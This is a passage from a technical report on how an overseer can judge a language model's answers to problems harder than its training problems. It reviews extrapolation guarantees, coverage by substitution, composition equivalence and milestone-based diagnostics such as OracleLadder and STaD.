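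Even a certificate that was easy to obtain would suit the overseer poorly. It covers a predictor that the algorithm itself fitted, whereas the overseer usually has a language model that somebody else trained. It also bounds only the average error over the hard problems, not the error on the target.

Completeness also protects only weakly against false alarms, because it guarantees acceptance only when the training and test distributions match. Hard problems differ from easy ones by design, so an algorithm could reject every set of hard problems and still satisfy the definition. Some algorithms accept more distributions than the definition requires. For example, one algorithm for rules that compare a weighted sum with zero can accept any test distribution in a broad family that includes the standard normal distribution.

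### Rules that agree in training and diverge outside it

Collecting more data of the same kind does little to replace the assumption. Aguilar and colleagues calculate how well any method could choose between two rules using data from the training range alone. Suppose the rules differ by g (root-mean-square) within that range, and each answer has normal noise with standard deviation σ. With n examples, no method can identify the true rule, whichever of the two it is, with a probability above

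$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,g}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With g = 0.01 and σ = 1, the limit is 54% for 400 examples and 84% for 40,000. If the rules agree exactly in the training range, it stays at 50% however much data there is. And for any finite range and any tolerance, infinitely many rules agree to within that tolerance inside the range and differ by any amount outside it.

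For example, the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial (a sum of powers of x that approximates it near 0) differ by less than 0.01 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Aguilar and colleagues trained a neural network on values of the sine between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. With x as the input, its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 156% outside. With sin x and cos x as inputs, the same kind of network had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs repeat every 2π, so each test point has the same inputs as some point in the training range. But if the true rule had been the polynomial instead of the sine, this network's predictions would have been off by almost 100%.

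The modeller therefore breaks the tie by choosing the inputs, any transformation of the answers, and the type of model. These choices have to fit together. Aguilar and colleagues used data on about 2,400 planets outside the solar system to predict the orbital period from the orbit's size and the star's mass. They trained only on orbits smaller than half the Earth–Sun distance and tested on larger ones.

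| Inputs | Model | Error on larger orbits |
|---|---|---|
| Orbit size and star mass | Neural network | 79% |
| Logarithms of both | Neural network | 61% |
| Logarithms of both | Linear regression | 3.8% |

In Kepler's third law, the period grows with the orbit's size to the power of 1.5. The regression recovered this exponent almost exactly, with an estimate of 1.493, but the researchers already knew from Kepler that taking logarithms would make the relationship linear.

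Using the right periodic form for only some inputs can be worse than using it for none. On an artificial task with four periodic inputs that jointly affect the answer, the errors were 0.50 to 0.60 when only some inputs had the right form and 0.35 when none did. In a related test, a frequency 10% too low gave a smaller error inside the training range than the correct frequency did, but about 30 times the correct frequency's error outside it.

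Data from just past the training range can also help break the tie. Aguilar and colleagues fit a model with each candidate set of inputs on the main training range and keep the set with the lowest error on a narrow strip beyond it. With four candidates for the sine, this method picked the right one in all 300 trials, while cross-validation, which tests on held-out data from inside the range, picked it in 81%. For the overseer, the strip would be solved problems slightly harder than those in the training set. The method works only if the right candidate is on the list, and it can't choose between two candidates whose predictions differ only beyond the strip.

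### Smooth rules and exact rules

A narrow enough class of rules can support extrapolation well past the training range. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves an extrapolation guarantee for holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series reproduces them around every point. Each input coordinate lies between −1 and 1 in training but can lie anywhere between −ω and ω in the test, for some ω above 1.

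The guarantee limits the largest error anywhere in the wider range, so it holds for every test distribution whose support is within that range. The overseer must know the range of each coordinate, but not how often each value occurs. With noise-free answers, the bound also shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Adcock and colleagues contrast this with the usual bounds, which add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions and so never fall below it.

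The width of the test range determines how smooth the function has to be. If the error is to fall roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, one of the conditions is

$$\left[\left(\omega + \sqrt{\omega^2 - 1}\right)^3 - 1\right] B < s$$

where B adds up how rough the function is in each coordinate and s is a fixed allowance. For ω = 1.25, the bracket is 2³ − 1 = 7. For ω = 5/3, it is 3³ − 1 = 26, so the function's total roughness has to be almost four times smaller. The theorem also limits the size of the functions, because without such a limit a tiny difference inside the range could grow without bound outside it, as it does for the sine and the polynomial.

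The solutions of many physical equations vary this smoothly with their parameters, but the answer to a word problem doesn't vary smoothly with its wording.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, make the stronger claim that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes with an exact equivalent of the rule that produced the data. Many neural networks build their output from straight pieces and continue in a straight line outside the training range. If such a network learned x² between −1 and 4 and had exactly the right value and slope at 4, it would return 64 at x = 10 instead of 100. It can extrapolate a linear rule because it can represent that rule exactly.

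Rocha and colleagues also compare ways of recognising which distant queries a model can answer, using a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. The training data and the exact rule together determine the answer to 56.3% of the distant queries, and a model that has recovered the rule can identify which ones. Ensembles of neural networks gave confident but wrong answers to these queries, while distance scores rated the same queries as the most uncertain. The researchers used the wave's true law to decide which queries count as answerable, but an overseer with a natural problem doesn't have the true law for it.

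Adcock and colleagues' theorem is evidence against the word "only" in the claim. Its networks only approximate the function, yet their error outside the training range can become arbitrarily small. The theorem does support a weaker version of the claim, because someone still has to know that the function belongs to the right class.

### Coverage by substitution

If a problem consists of discrete parts in fixed positions, coverage can be an exact property of the training data that requires no encoder or distance measure. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage by which parts of a problem are interchangeable. For example, a question may require two steps, first finding a person and then looking up a fact about them.

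| Person | Relation | Fact | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | brother | city | Oslo |
| Carl | son | city | Oslo |
| Anna | brother | job | baker |
| Carl | son | job | ? |

The first three rows are training data. "Anna's brother" and "Carl's son" both occur with "city", with the same answer. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in every context they share, so these two are 1-equivalent. Swapping one for the other in the third row produces the fourth row, whose predicted answer is therefore "baker".

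The substitution graph has a point for every possible input and a line between any two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of a training set is the set of all inputs connected to a training example by some path in this graph. The question about Carl's son is in the 1-coverage, because a line connects it to the third row. It would be in the 2-coverage if the training data also included a question about language for each fragment, and both questions had the same answer.

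One shared context is weak evidence that two phrases refer to the same person. Suppose Dora's uncle is not Anna's brother but a teacher who also lives in Oslo. If the training data mention only his city, "Dora's uncle" is 1-equivalent to "Anna's brother", and substitution gives "baker" for his job. The question counts as covered but the answer is wrong, so the test gives false assurance. Requiring more shared contexts (a larger k) makes false matches rarer. With 50 equally likely answers in each context, two different people match by chance in one context with probability 1/50, and in two contexts with probability 1/2,500.

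Chang and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on a two-step task with 50 tokens and a random lookup table for each step. The 10,000 training examples used 70% of the entries in each table. The main test problems combined familiar entries in new ways, and all of them were within the 1-coverage. Accuracy was higher on problems that were still covered at a higher k. On problems with a low k, it improved slowly, even over 50,000 passes through the data. On a separate set of problems outside the coverage, accuracy stayed near chance, about 1/50.

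Chang and colleagues deliberately removed other ways to generalize, so the 1/50 figure is only weak evidence about what language models can do elsewhere. If the first step were addition, a model could work out 7 + 4 from 4 + 7 without any shared context. If both steps used the same table, an entry learned in one step would also help in the other. A missing entry in a random table can't be inferred in either of these ways, so no method could do better than chance.

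Chang and colleagues prove that, for n tokens, the two-step task takes roughly n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) random examples to bring all the new combinations of familiar entries into the k-coverage. They measured an exponent of 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. The exponent stayed about the same as the model grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

Substitution works badly if one part of the input affects the answer in two ways. If the relation both helps identify the person and changes how the second step works, "Anna's brother" and "Carl's son" aren't interchangeable, even when they are the same man. On a task like this, the model reached 96% accuracy only after 36,000 passes through 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible examples. Training the model to write down the intermediate result before the answer reduced the data it needed, but didn't fully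 solve the problem.

### New combinations that compute old functions

A problem can look new even when the model has already learned the function needed to solve it. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained models on sequences of simple functions, such as sorting a string of letters or keeping only its vowels. Sorting "orange" and then keeping the vowels gives "aeo", and so does keeping the vowels and then sorting. If the model trained on one order, the other is an unseen sequence that computes a familiar function. Pruthi and colleagues call two such sequences composition equivalent.

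On random one-to-one mappings, where no two sequences compute the same function, small transformers that output only the final result got none of the unseen sequences right at any length from two to six. On string functions, their accuracy depended on how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training data.

The result also depended on how strictly the researchers defined equivalence. They compared the outputs of each pair of sequences on 1,000 random inputs and linked the pair if the outputs matched often enough to meet a cutoff. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed one class. The table shows accuracy at different cutoffs.

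| Share of matching outputs needed for a link | No test sequence shares a class with training | All test sequences do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

At the 95% cutoff, two sequences that match on 90% of inputs can count as unrelated, so many of the supposedly new test sequences are near-copies of training ones. Someone who built a benchmark this way would see 84% accuracy and might conclude that the model can combine functions in new ways.

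Pruthi and colleagues also varied module coverage, which is how often each function appears in each position, and next to each other function, in training compared with the test. For sequences of m functions, they measure the shift in positions by

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i} q_j(i)\,\ln\frac{q_j(i)}{p_j(i)}$$

where pⱼ(i) and qⱼ(i) are the shares of training and test sequences with function i in position j. Suppose there are two functions, and one of them comes first in 10% of the training sequences and 50% of the test sequences. The first position then contributes 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, before dividing by m. If that function never came first in training, the shift would be infinite.

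Accuracy fell as this shift grew, even for models that Pruthi and colleagues had trained to write out every intermediate result. But these models were almost perfect on unseen sequences of the length they had trained on, even with random mappings. A reasoning model that writes out its steps may therefore handle a new function that a model answering directly would get wrong.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar result on real programs when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Accuracy improved substantially when the training data included other implementations of the same function, but very little otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern. The programs also differed in length and structure, so the researchers don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gap.

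Composition equivalence can lead an overseer to a false alarm or to false assurance. A checklist of familiar combinations will wrongly flag a target that is an old function in a new form. A model that does well on many new-looking practice problems may be reusing functions it already knows, so it may still fail on a target that needs a new one.

### Problems whose structure nobody has written down

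Natural problems rarely come with the description these methods need. To compute k-coverage for the savings-account problem, the overseer would have to divide its text into fixed positions, list everything that could fill each one, and search the model's whole training set for shared contexts. For most language models, only the developer has that training set. Chang and colleagues suggest that limited coverage could explain why a model that learns "B is a parent of A" may not infer that A is a child of B. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments used only synthetic tasks.

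The methods are more practical where people designed the structure. Database queries, programs built from a short list of functions, and simulations with a few bounded parameters have parts that someone can list. If part of a larger problem takes one of these forms, an overseer could compute coverage for that part, but not for the step of translating the problem into that form. Composition equivalence is the easiest of these properties to check, because it only requires running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs.

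The disagreement region also suggests a check that doesn't require a complete description. If two plausible rules fit all the training problems but give different answers to the target, then the training data don't determine the target's answer. In the savings example, one rule might subtract the yearly fee before adding interest and another afterwards. Starting from $100, with 10% interest and a $5 fee, these rules give $104.50 and $105. If no training problem combines a percentage with a fee, both rules fit the data, and the overseer has to find out which order the bank uses. Failing to find such a pair is much weaker evidence, because the overseer may not have thought of the other rule.

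## Splitting a hard problem into subtasks that can be checked

Parts of a problem may be checkable even when nobody can check the whole. In the savings example, an overseer may be unable to judge a formula for the balance after n years but can easily check how much a customer deposits in one year. Such parts can serve as milestones, which are subtasks with their own checkable answers. A model that solves every milestone separately but fails the whole problem has a composition gap.

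*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces OracleLadder, a procedure for locating a model's failures on mathematical problems.

1. A strong model, the teacher, reads the problem and a reference solution and writes a roadmap, which is a list of self-contained milestones with answers. The last step, which combines the milestone answers, stays private because its answer is the answer to the whole problem.
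2. A program checks that each milestone answer has the right format and tries to catch any that give away the final answer.
3. The tested model attempts each milestone alone, eight times. It passes the milestone test if it solves every milestone at least once.
4. The model attempts the whole problem eight times with no help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with the roadmap and the milestone answers. A program grades its answers by comparing them symbolically with the reference answer.
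5. The least help that produces at least one correct answer, together with the milestone test, determines the category.

| Least help that solves the whole problem | Passes the milestone test | Fails the milestone test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solved directly | Solved directly |
| Roadmap | Roadmap gap | Missing-milestone gap |
| Roadmap and milestone answers | Milestone-execution gap | Missing-milestone gap |
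| No level of help solves it | Strict composition gap | Capability gap |

Wang and colleagues call the strict composition gap the "composition gap". This report adds "strict" to distinguish it from the usual meaning, because here the model fails even when its prompt includes the roadmap and every milestone answer.

### A worked roadmap

In one of the problems, Josef travels 60 km in an hour and a half, first on a train at 50 km/h and then by bicycle. The distance he cycles (v, in km) and his cycling speed (r, in km/h) are whole numbers. The question is how long he cycled, and the possible answers are 30, 36 and 60 minutes. A teacher's roadmap for it was:

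| Milestone | Teacher's answer |
|---|---|
| Write an equation for the total time | (60 − v)/50 + v/r = 3/2 |
| Rewrite it as a product of two factors | (50 − r)(v + 15) = 750 |
| List the whole-number pairs (v, r) | (10, 20), (35, 15), (60, 10) |
| State the cycling times in minutes | 30, 36, 60 |

Wang and colleagues give this roadmap as an example of leakage. The last milestone is the final answer, so a model given all the milestone answers only has to copy the last one. They left such roadmaps out of their main results.

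The third answer is also wrong. Cycling 35 km at 15 km/h takes 2 hours 20 minutes, which is longer than the whole journey. The correct pairs are (10, 20), (15, 25) and (35, 35). A model that used the teacher's list could fail because of these errors, so the overseer has to check the milestone answers as carefully as the model's.

### Controls

A roadmap makes the prompt longer and encourages the model to work in steps, which might help even if the roadmap were useless. OracleLadder therefore has three controls: a roadmap from a different problem, generic advice to break the problem into smaller steps, and the correct roadmap with milestone answers from other problems. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that the researchers had trained further on mathematics.

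| What the model received | Problems solved at least once (of 354) |
|---|---|
| No help | 96 |
| Roadmap from a different problem | 78 |
| Generic advice | 96 |
| Correct roadmap | 123 |
| Correct roadmap, wrong answers | 119 |
| Correct roadmap, correct answers | 140 |

The wrong plan made results worse and the generic plan made no difference, so the benefit came from the content of the correct roadmap. Wrong answers had surprisingly little harmful effect. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model in the study, solved 163 problems when the answers were right and 160 when they were wrong. It may have detected the wrong answers or worked through the steps again in both cases.

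### Results on a screened set

Wang and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on 354 problems. The table gives the number of problems in each category.

| Model | Solved directly | Strict composition gap | Capability gap | Roadmap gap | Missing-milestone gap | Milestone-execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76 | 171 | 31 | 42 | 11 | 23 |
| The same, further trained with rewards for final answers | 106 | 155 | 29 | 44 | 11 | 9 |
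| The same, further trained with rewards for final answers and milestones | 96 | 167 | 22 | 40 | 10 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 161 | 118 | 22 | 33 | 6 | 14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52 | 171 | 57 | 38 | 15 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 143 | 125 | 46 | 25 | 9 | 6 |

The strict composition gap is the largest category of failure for all six models, covering 33% to 48% of the problems. The researchers selected the problems for this pattern, so these shares don't describe mathematical problems in general. They started with 2,000 problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and the teacher wrote valid roadmaps for 1,024 of them. They then kept only problems that Qwen3-8B-Base failed in all eight attempts even though it solved every milestone at least once. Removing problems with fewer than two milestones left 354.

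Every problem in the set therefore started out as an apparent composition gap for one model. That model's 171 strict composition gaps make up 48% of the final set but only 17% of the 1,024 problems with valid roadmaps. The 17% is a rough figure because nobody retested the problems that the screen removed.

A different screening model would have selected different problems. When Wang and colleagues screened MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, for problems that a model failed four times in a row, they kept 1% with gpt-oss-20b and 69% with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The ranking of models depends less on which model does the screening. Within the 354 problems, repeating the screen with each of the six models in turn left the ranking of the others much the same, with an average Kendall rank correlation of 0.80.

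### One success in eight attempts

The milestone test is easy to pass because a model needs to solve each step only once in eight attempts. A model that solves a step in 20% of its attempts passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 0.83. If a problem has three such steps, and they succeed or fail independently, the model gets all three right in a single run with probability 0.2³, or 0.008.

| Success rate on each of three steps | Passes all three milestones | Gets all three right in one run | Does so at least once in eight runs |
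|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 50% | 99% | 12.5% | 66% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 73% | Over 99.9% |

The 20% model would often pass every milestone and then fail the whole problem because it was unreliable at each step, even if it had no trouble combining them.

Giving the model both the roadmap and the milestone answers rules out unreliable milestone-solving as an explanation of the strict composition gap. If that were the model's only weakness, it would succeed once it had the answers, and the problem would count as a milestone-execution gap. Giving it only the roadmap doesn't rule this out, because it still has to solve every step.

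The argument assumes that the model uses the answers it receives, which is uncertain for DeepSeek-V3.1. The argument also leaves out the private last step, which the model never attempts alone. If the model succeeds at that step 5% of the time, it will fail all eight attempts with probability 0.66. A strict composition gap may therefore come from a last step that is hard in itself.

The pass rule also affects which model ranks higher on the whole problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 was right in 28.4% of its unaided attempts and gpt-oss-20b in 25.7%, but gpt-oss-20b solved more problems at least once (45.5% against 40.4%). The share of correct attempts is the more relevant measure for an overseer who will see only one answer.

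### What the unsolved problems contained

Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that the Qwen model from the control experiment had failed at every level of help.

| Judgement | Problems |
|---|---|
| The roadmap lacked a necessary step | 50 |
| The reference answer was faulty or ambiguous | 26 |
| Genuine failure to combine the steps | 18 |
| Too hard for the model | 5 |
| A milestone made no sense on its own | 1 |

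They agreed on 67 of the 100 problems. Where they disagreed, a fixed rule favoured explanations other than a composition failure, so the 18 problems classed as composition failures are ones that both had independently judged that way.

Most of these 18 were also doubtful. When the researchers ran the same model on them again, it solved 11 at least once, including six with no help. They later gave another 8-billion-parameter Qwen model the roadmaps and milestone answers, and graded its attempts by hand. It solved 16 of the 18 at least once. Five of the 18 had faulty reference answers, and one of those five also had wrong milestone answers.

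One problem, which asks for an area and has the correct answer 19/4, shows the failure clearly. The second Qwen model solved both milestones in all eight attempts, but when its prompt included both milestone answers, it answered 5 or 65/4 every time. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts. Real composition failures therefore occur, but they may be a small part of the 33–48%.

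Grading errors account for some of the rest. The grading program could reject a correct answer in an unusual format. For example, when a question had two parts, it read only the last answer the model had marked as final. An automated review with GPT-5.5 attributed 22% to 29% of each model's strict composition gaps to grading or faulty reference answers, and removing these lowers the range from 33–48% to 24–37%. That correction is uncertain too, because the researchers had found 20 such problems among those the review covered, and the review identified only 6 of them. The corrected range also still includes problems whose roadmaps lack a step, which were half of the 100 the researchers examined.

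### Whether the milestone test predicts success

On this set, a model that passed every milestone was hardly more likely to solve the whole problem. Together, the six models solved 30% of the problems without help when they had passed every milestone, and 27% when they had failed one. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 41% and 39%.

The screening probably weakened the relationship. It kept only problems whose milestones an 8-billion-parameter model could solve, which left few difficult milestones for any model to fail. A test on unscreened problems might find a stronger relationship. Theory and training experiments also give reasons to expect that skill on the parts won't always carry over to the whole.

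The test can raise many false alarms. Wang and colleagues ran it with the second Qwen model on 35 hard problems from MATH500. The model failed at least one milestone on every problem but solved 16 of them without help, so a rule that flagged every problem with a failed milestone would have wrongly flagged those 16. The model may have reached the answer by another route, or the program may have rejected correct milestone answers.

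### Who writes the roadmap, and how finely

Two replications, the MATH500 experiment and a similar one on 38 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, reproduced only part of the main result. On AIME, the model solved 17 problems with the correct roadmap, 5 with a wrong plan, 5 with a generic plan and 2 with no help. On MATH500, its success rate per attempt rose from 10.0% with no help to 37.9% with the correct roadmap, but was below 10% with the wrong or generic plan.

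The strict composition gap almost disappeared on AIME and MATH500. The model passed the milestone test on only one AIME problem and no MATH500 problem, so nearly all of its remaining failures counted as capability gaps. It solved 38% of the AIME milestones and 29% of the MATH500 ones. The screen for these sets required the model to fail the whole problem but not to pass the milestones. The teacher also had only the final answer, not a reference solution, and wrote about five milestones per problem, compared with 2.2 in the main set. Because these changes were made together, the replications can't show which one mattered most.

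The number of milestones affects the result because the model has to pass all of them. If it passes each one independently with probability 0.9, it passes two with probability 0.81 and seven with probability 0.48. A roadmap with more milestones can therefore turn a strict composition gap into a capability gap even if the model hasn't changed.

Wang and colleagues saw this with a second teacher, an open model called Inkling. They compared how gpt-oss-20b did on 53 problems with each teacher's roadmaps. The result (solved at least once, or never solved) was the same for 83% of the problems with the roadmap alone, and for 87% with the milestone answers added. Chance alone would give about 51%, given how many problems the model solved with each teacher's roadmaps. For coarse (two milestones) and fine (about eight) roadmaps from the original teacher, the agreement was 85%.

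The categories were much less stable. The researchers compared the categories of 39 problems under each teacher's roadmap. The category stayed the same for the 22 problems that the model solved directly and changed for the other 17, 11 of which moved from the strict composition gap to the capability gap. Inkling's roadmaps had 7.0 milestones per problem, and the model solved 53% of them. The original roadmaps had 2.2 per problem, and it solved 94%. When the model had to solve only half of the milestones to pass, seven of the 17 problems kept their category. An overseer should therefore rely more on whether a roadmap helped than on the category, and should compare categories only between roadmaps of similar length.

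A small experiment with programming problems suggests that complete roadmaps also matter. The milestones were helper functions, and the researchers accepted a roadmap only if the teacher's full program passed the problem's tests, which left 10 of 31 problems. The model passed the tests in 6.5% of attempts with no help, 41.2% with the plan, and 88.8% with working helper functions. With the helpers, it solved all ten problems at least once, so there were no strict composition gaps. Ten problems are too few to estimate how common such gaps are in programming, but the result fits the finding that many apparent gaps come from a missing step.

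### A split that suits the solver

A complete and correct split into subtasks can still be a poor one for a particular model. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026), two networks see examples of inputs and outputs and have to find a program that fits them. One network splits the task into subgoals, and the other, the solver, writes a short program for each.

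Suppose the input is the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 and the output is 14, 4. One solution subtracts 2 from each number, keeps the positive results and doubles them. The first subgoal is 7, −1, 2, −2, −1. A predicted subgoal of 7, 0, 2, 3, −1 agrees in three of five places but is useless, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers, 0 and −1. Training that rewards only similarity to the reference subgoal would treat this prediction as nearly correct.

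Zenkner and colleagues compared two ways of training the splitting network, with the same solver in each case. Both methods used the reference subgoals, but one also rewarded subgoals from which the solver was more likely to write the reference program. These are the results on Deepcoder, a set of list-processing tasks.

| | Trained on reference subgoals only | Also trained with feedback from the solver |
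|---|---|---|
| Subgoals identical to the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Steps for which the solver wrote the reference program | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Whole tasks solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |
| Whole tasks solved, longer than in training | 33.3% | 40.7% |

The feedback produced subgoals that matched the reference much less often but suited the solver better. On a set of string-processing tasks that allow only one order of steps, the two methods did equally well, which suggests the gain comes from choosing among several possible splits.

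Reference subgoals were still better overall. Given them directly, the solver solved 94.7% of the ordinary Deepcoder tasks and 79.8% of the longer ones. But it solved about 63 of the combined 2,000 tasks only with the subgoals adapted to it. An overseer who sees a model fail with one set of subgoals should therefore try another before concluding that the problem is beyond the model. The training method is of little use for an unsolved problem, because the feedback is calculated from a known correct program.

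### Revealing one step at a time

OracleLadder reveals all the milestone answers at once, while *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) reveals them one at a time and records how many the model needs. Its example is a grade-school problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A model that can't work out her daily earnings is first told that she uses seven eggs, and still fails. It is then told that nine are left to sell, and answers $18. The model needed two revealed steps, which suggests that it had trouble with the subtraction.

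A single problem doesn't prove much about a skill such as subtraction, so An and colleagues group the steps into skills and look for those that recur. They tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on date and time arithmetic, grade-school math problems and hard MATH problems. Two of the models each solved about 32% of the date and time problems, but they had different weaknesses. Some problems require finding when two people are both free and counting the possible meeting times. When given every step but the last, one model still failed 23% of these problems, and the other failed 8%.

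To check that the revealed answers caused the gains, An and colleagues replaced them with placeholders such as "[VALUE]". The models then solved only 8% to 14% of the problems they had solved with the real answers, which rules out rewording as the main cause. But a revealed answer also leaves the model with fewer steps to get right. A model that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time solves the whole problem 33% of the time, and 64% of the time once it has three of the answers. The step whose answer first lets the model succeed may therefore be no harder for it than the others. The researchers made only one deterministic attempt at each level, so they have no success rates to show whether the model failed because one step was especially hard or because it had many steps to get right.

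They also tested the subtasks in isolation and concluded that such tests overstate what a model can do. In one of their results, however, the tests appear to understate it. The models scored 11% to 29% on subtasks that required extracting numbers from a text, yet they solved 78% to 94% of the grade-school problems, which require reading the numbers. The wording or grading of those subtasks probably caused the low scores, and an overseer who took them literally would raise many false alarms.

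The choice of teacher mattered less here than it did for OracleLadder's categories. With a second teacher, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common trouble spots stayed the same. This measures agreement on a model's general weaknesses; agreement on any one problem could be lower.

### Without a reference solution

All of these methods start from problems that somebody has already solved. The main OracleLadder roadmaps came from reference solutions. An and colleagues don't need a full solution, but they keep a problem only if the teacher reaches its known final answer at every level of help. An overseer with an unsolved problem has neither a reference solution nor a known answer, so they can't tell which level of help, if any, led to a correct answer, and can't use the five categories.

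A teacher without the solution is also likely to produce a worse roadmap. When the researchers examined unsolved problems, half of the roadmaps lacked a necessary step even though the teacher had the solution. Without it, a teacher may choose a route that doesn't lead to the answer, and every milestone along that route could still be correct.

The overseer can still test the model on any milestone whose answer somebody can check, and can sometimes use the milestones to check the final answer. Suppose the savings account starts empty, the customer deposits $50 a month, and at the end of each year the bank adds 10% interest on the balance from the start of the year and takes a $5 fee. There are two easy milestones:

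- In one year, the deposits minus the fee come to 600 − 5 = $595.
- A balance of B at the start of a year becomes 1.1B + 595 at the end.

The model's answer to the whole problem is 5,950(1.1ⁿ − 1). The overseer can apply the second milestone three times, which gives $595, $1,249.50 and $1,969.45, and compare these amounts with the formula's, which are the same. This comparison tests how the model combined the steps, which checking the milestones alone doesn't do. It can't reveal an error that the milestones and the formula share. For example, if the bank takes the fee before adding interest, the yearly amount is $594.50, and both calculations are wrong even though they agree.

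Sometimes the overseer can check the last step completely, for instance with a Lean proof that the final answer follows from the milestones. If the milestones are also proven, the overseer has verified the answer and needs no diagnostic.

When only some of the steps can be checked, other tests can still reveal problems:

- Give several models the milestones and their answers, without the original question, and ask for the final answer. An and colleagues used a similar test on solved problems, and a model recovered the known answer for 88% to 99% of them. Without a known answer, disagreement is a sign that the roadmap lacks a step or that the last step is hard. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the models may make the same mistake.
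- Compare the model's final answers with no help, with the roadmap and with the milestone answers. If they differ, at least one is wrong.
- Replace a milestone answer with a wrong one. If the final answer stays the same, the model either noticed the error or doesn't depend on that milestone, so passing it says little about the final answer.

None of these tests gives a probability that the model is right. To estimate one, the overseer needs solved problems that differ from the training problems in the same way as the target does. The overseer writes a roadmap for each problem without looking at its solution, using about as many milestones as the target's roadmap has. The model passes a milestone if it solves it in, say, seven of eight attempts. Among the problems where the model passes every milestone, the share it still gets wrong as a whole estimates the rate of false assurance. There may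 be too few solved problems as hard as the target to measure this rate.

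## Why solving every subtask does not secure the whole problem

A model can pass every milestone and still get the whole problem wrong for at least three reasons. Small error rates on single steps add up over a long solution. A step can also appear in a context that the model didn't encounter when it was trained on that step alone. Finally, the model may not find the right sequence of steps, or may lose track of it partway through. In the savings example, the model might make an arithmetic slip in one of many yearly updates, misapply interest to a balance that already has a fee taken off, or leave the fee out of the formula.

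| Cause | What helps | What was wrong with the subtask test |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated errors | More reliable steps, or a check on every step of the full solution | Too few attempts to detect small error rates |
| Uncovered contexts | Training and testing on steps in combination | The subtasks differed from the steps as they occur in the whole |
| Missing or lost plan | A roadmap, or writing down intermediate results | The subtasks left out part of the work |

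### Errors that accumulate

If a model gets each step of an n-step solution right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets every step right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets a 50-step solution right 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), and at 95% per step, it gets a 20-step solution right 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To have a 95% chance of getting all 50 steps right, it needs about 99.9% accuracy on each.

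A few attempts per milestone can't confirm a very high success rate. Eight successes in eight attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 69%. To show with the same confidence that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, the overseer needs about 3,000 attempts without an error.

The product rule is a special case of a rule that always holds:

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = P(\text{step 1 right}) \times P(\text{step 2 right} \mid \text{step 1 right}) \times \cdots$$

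Each factor is the chance of getting a step right within a full solution, given that the earlier steps were right. The overseer usually doesn't know these chances and uses the success rates on isolated subtasks instead. If a step is harder within the whole problem than on its own, its isolated success rate is too high an estimate.

Even if the average rates carry over, errors can cluster. A model that misreads 5% of problems and gets every step of those problems wrong is right on 95% of steps and 95% of whole problems. A model that makes exactly one error in every 20-step solution is also right on 95% of steps, but solves no whole problems. The table gives the full range.

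| Steps | Accuracy per step | Whole right, errors spread out as much as possible | Whole right, independent errors | Whole right, errors all in the same solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 61% | 99% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |
| 100 | 98% | 0% | 13% | 98% |

A model can also get the final answer right more often than it gets every step right, because it may correct a mistake along the way, or the mistake may not affect the answer.

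### Cells and grids

The last row of the table matters for a study of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. In *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning*, Ingram and Merritt (2025) trained a small transformer (1.7 million parameters) on generated versions of 400 puzzles. They then adapted it separately to individual puzzles, using 400 examples each, and completed this for 302 puzzles. For 210 of these (69.5%), the adapted model got more than 80% of cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids. They conclude that the transformer architecture learns local patterns but can't combine them into a full solution.

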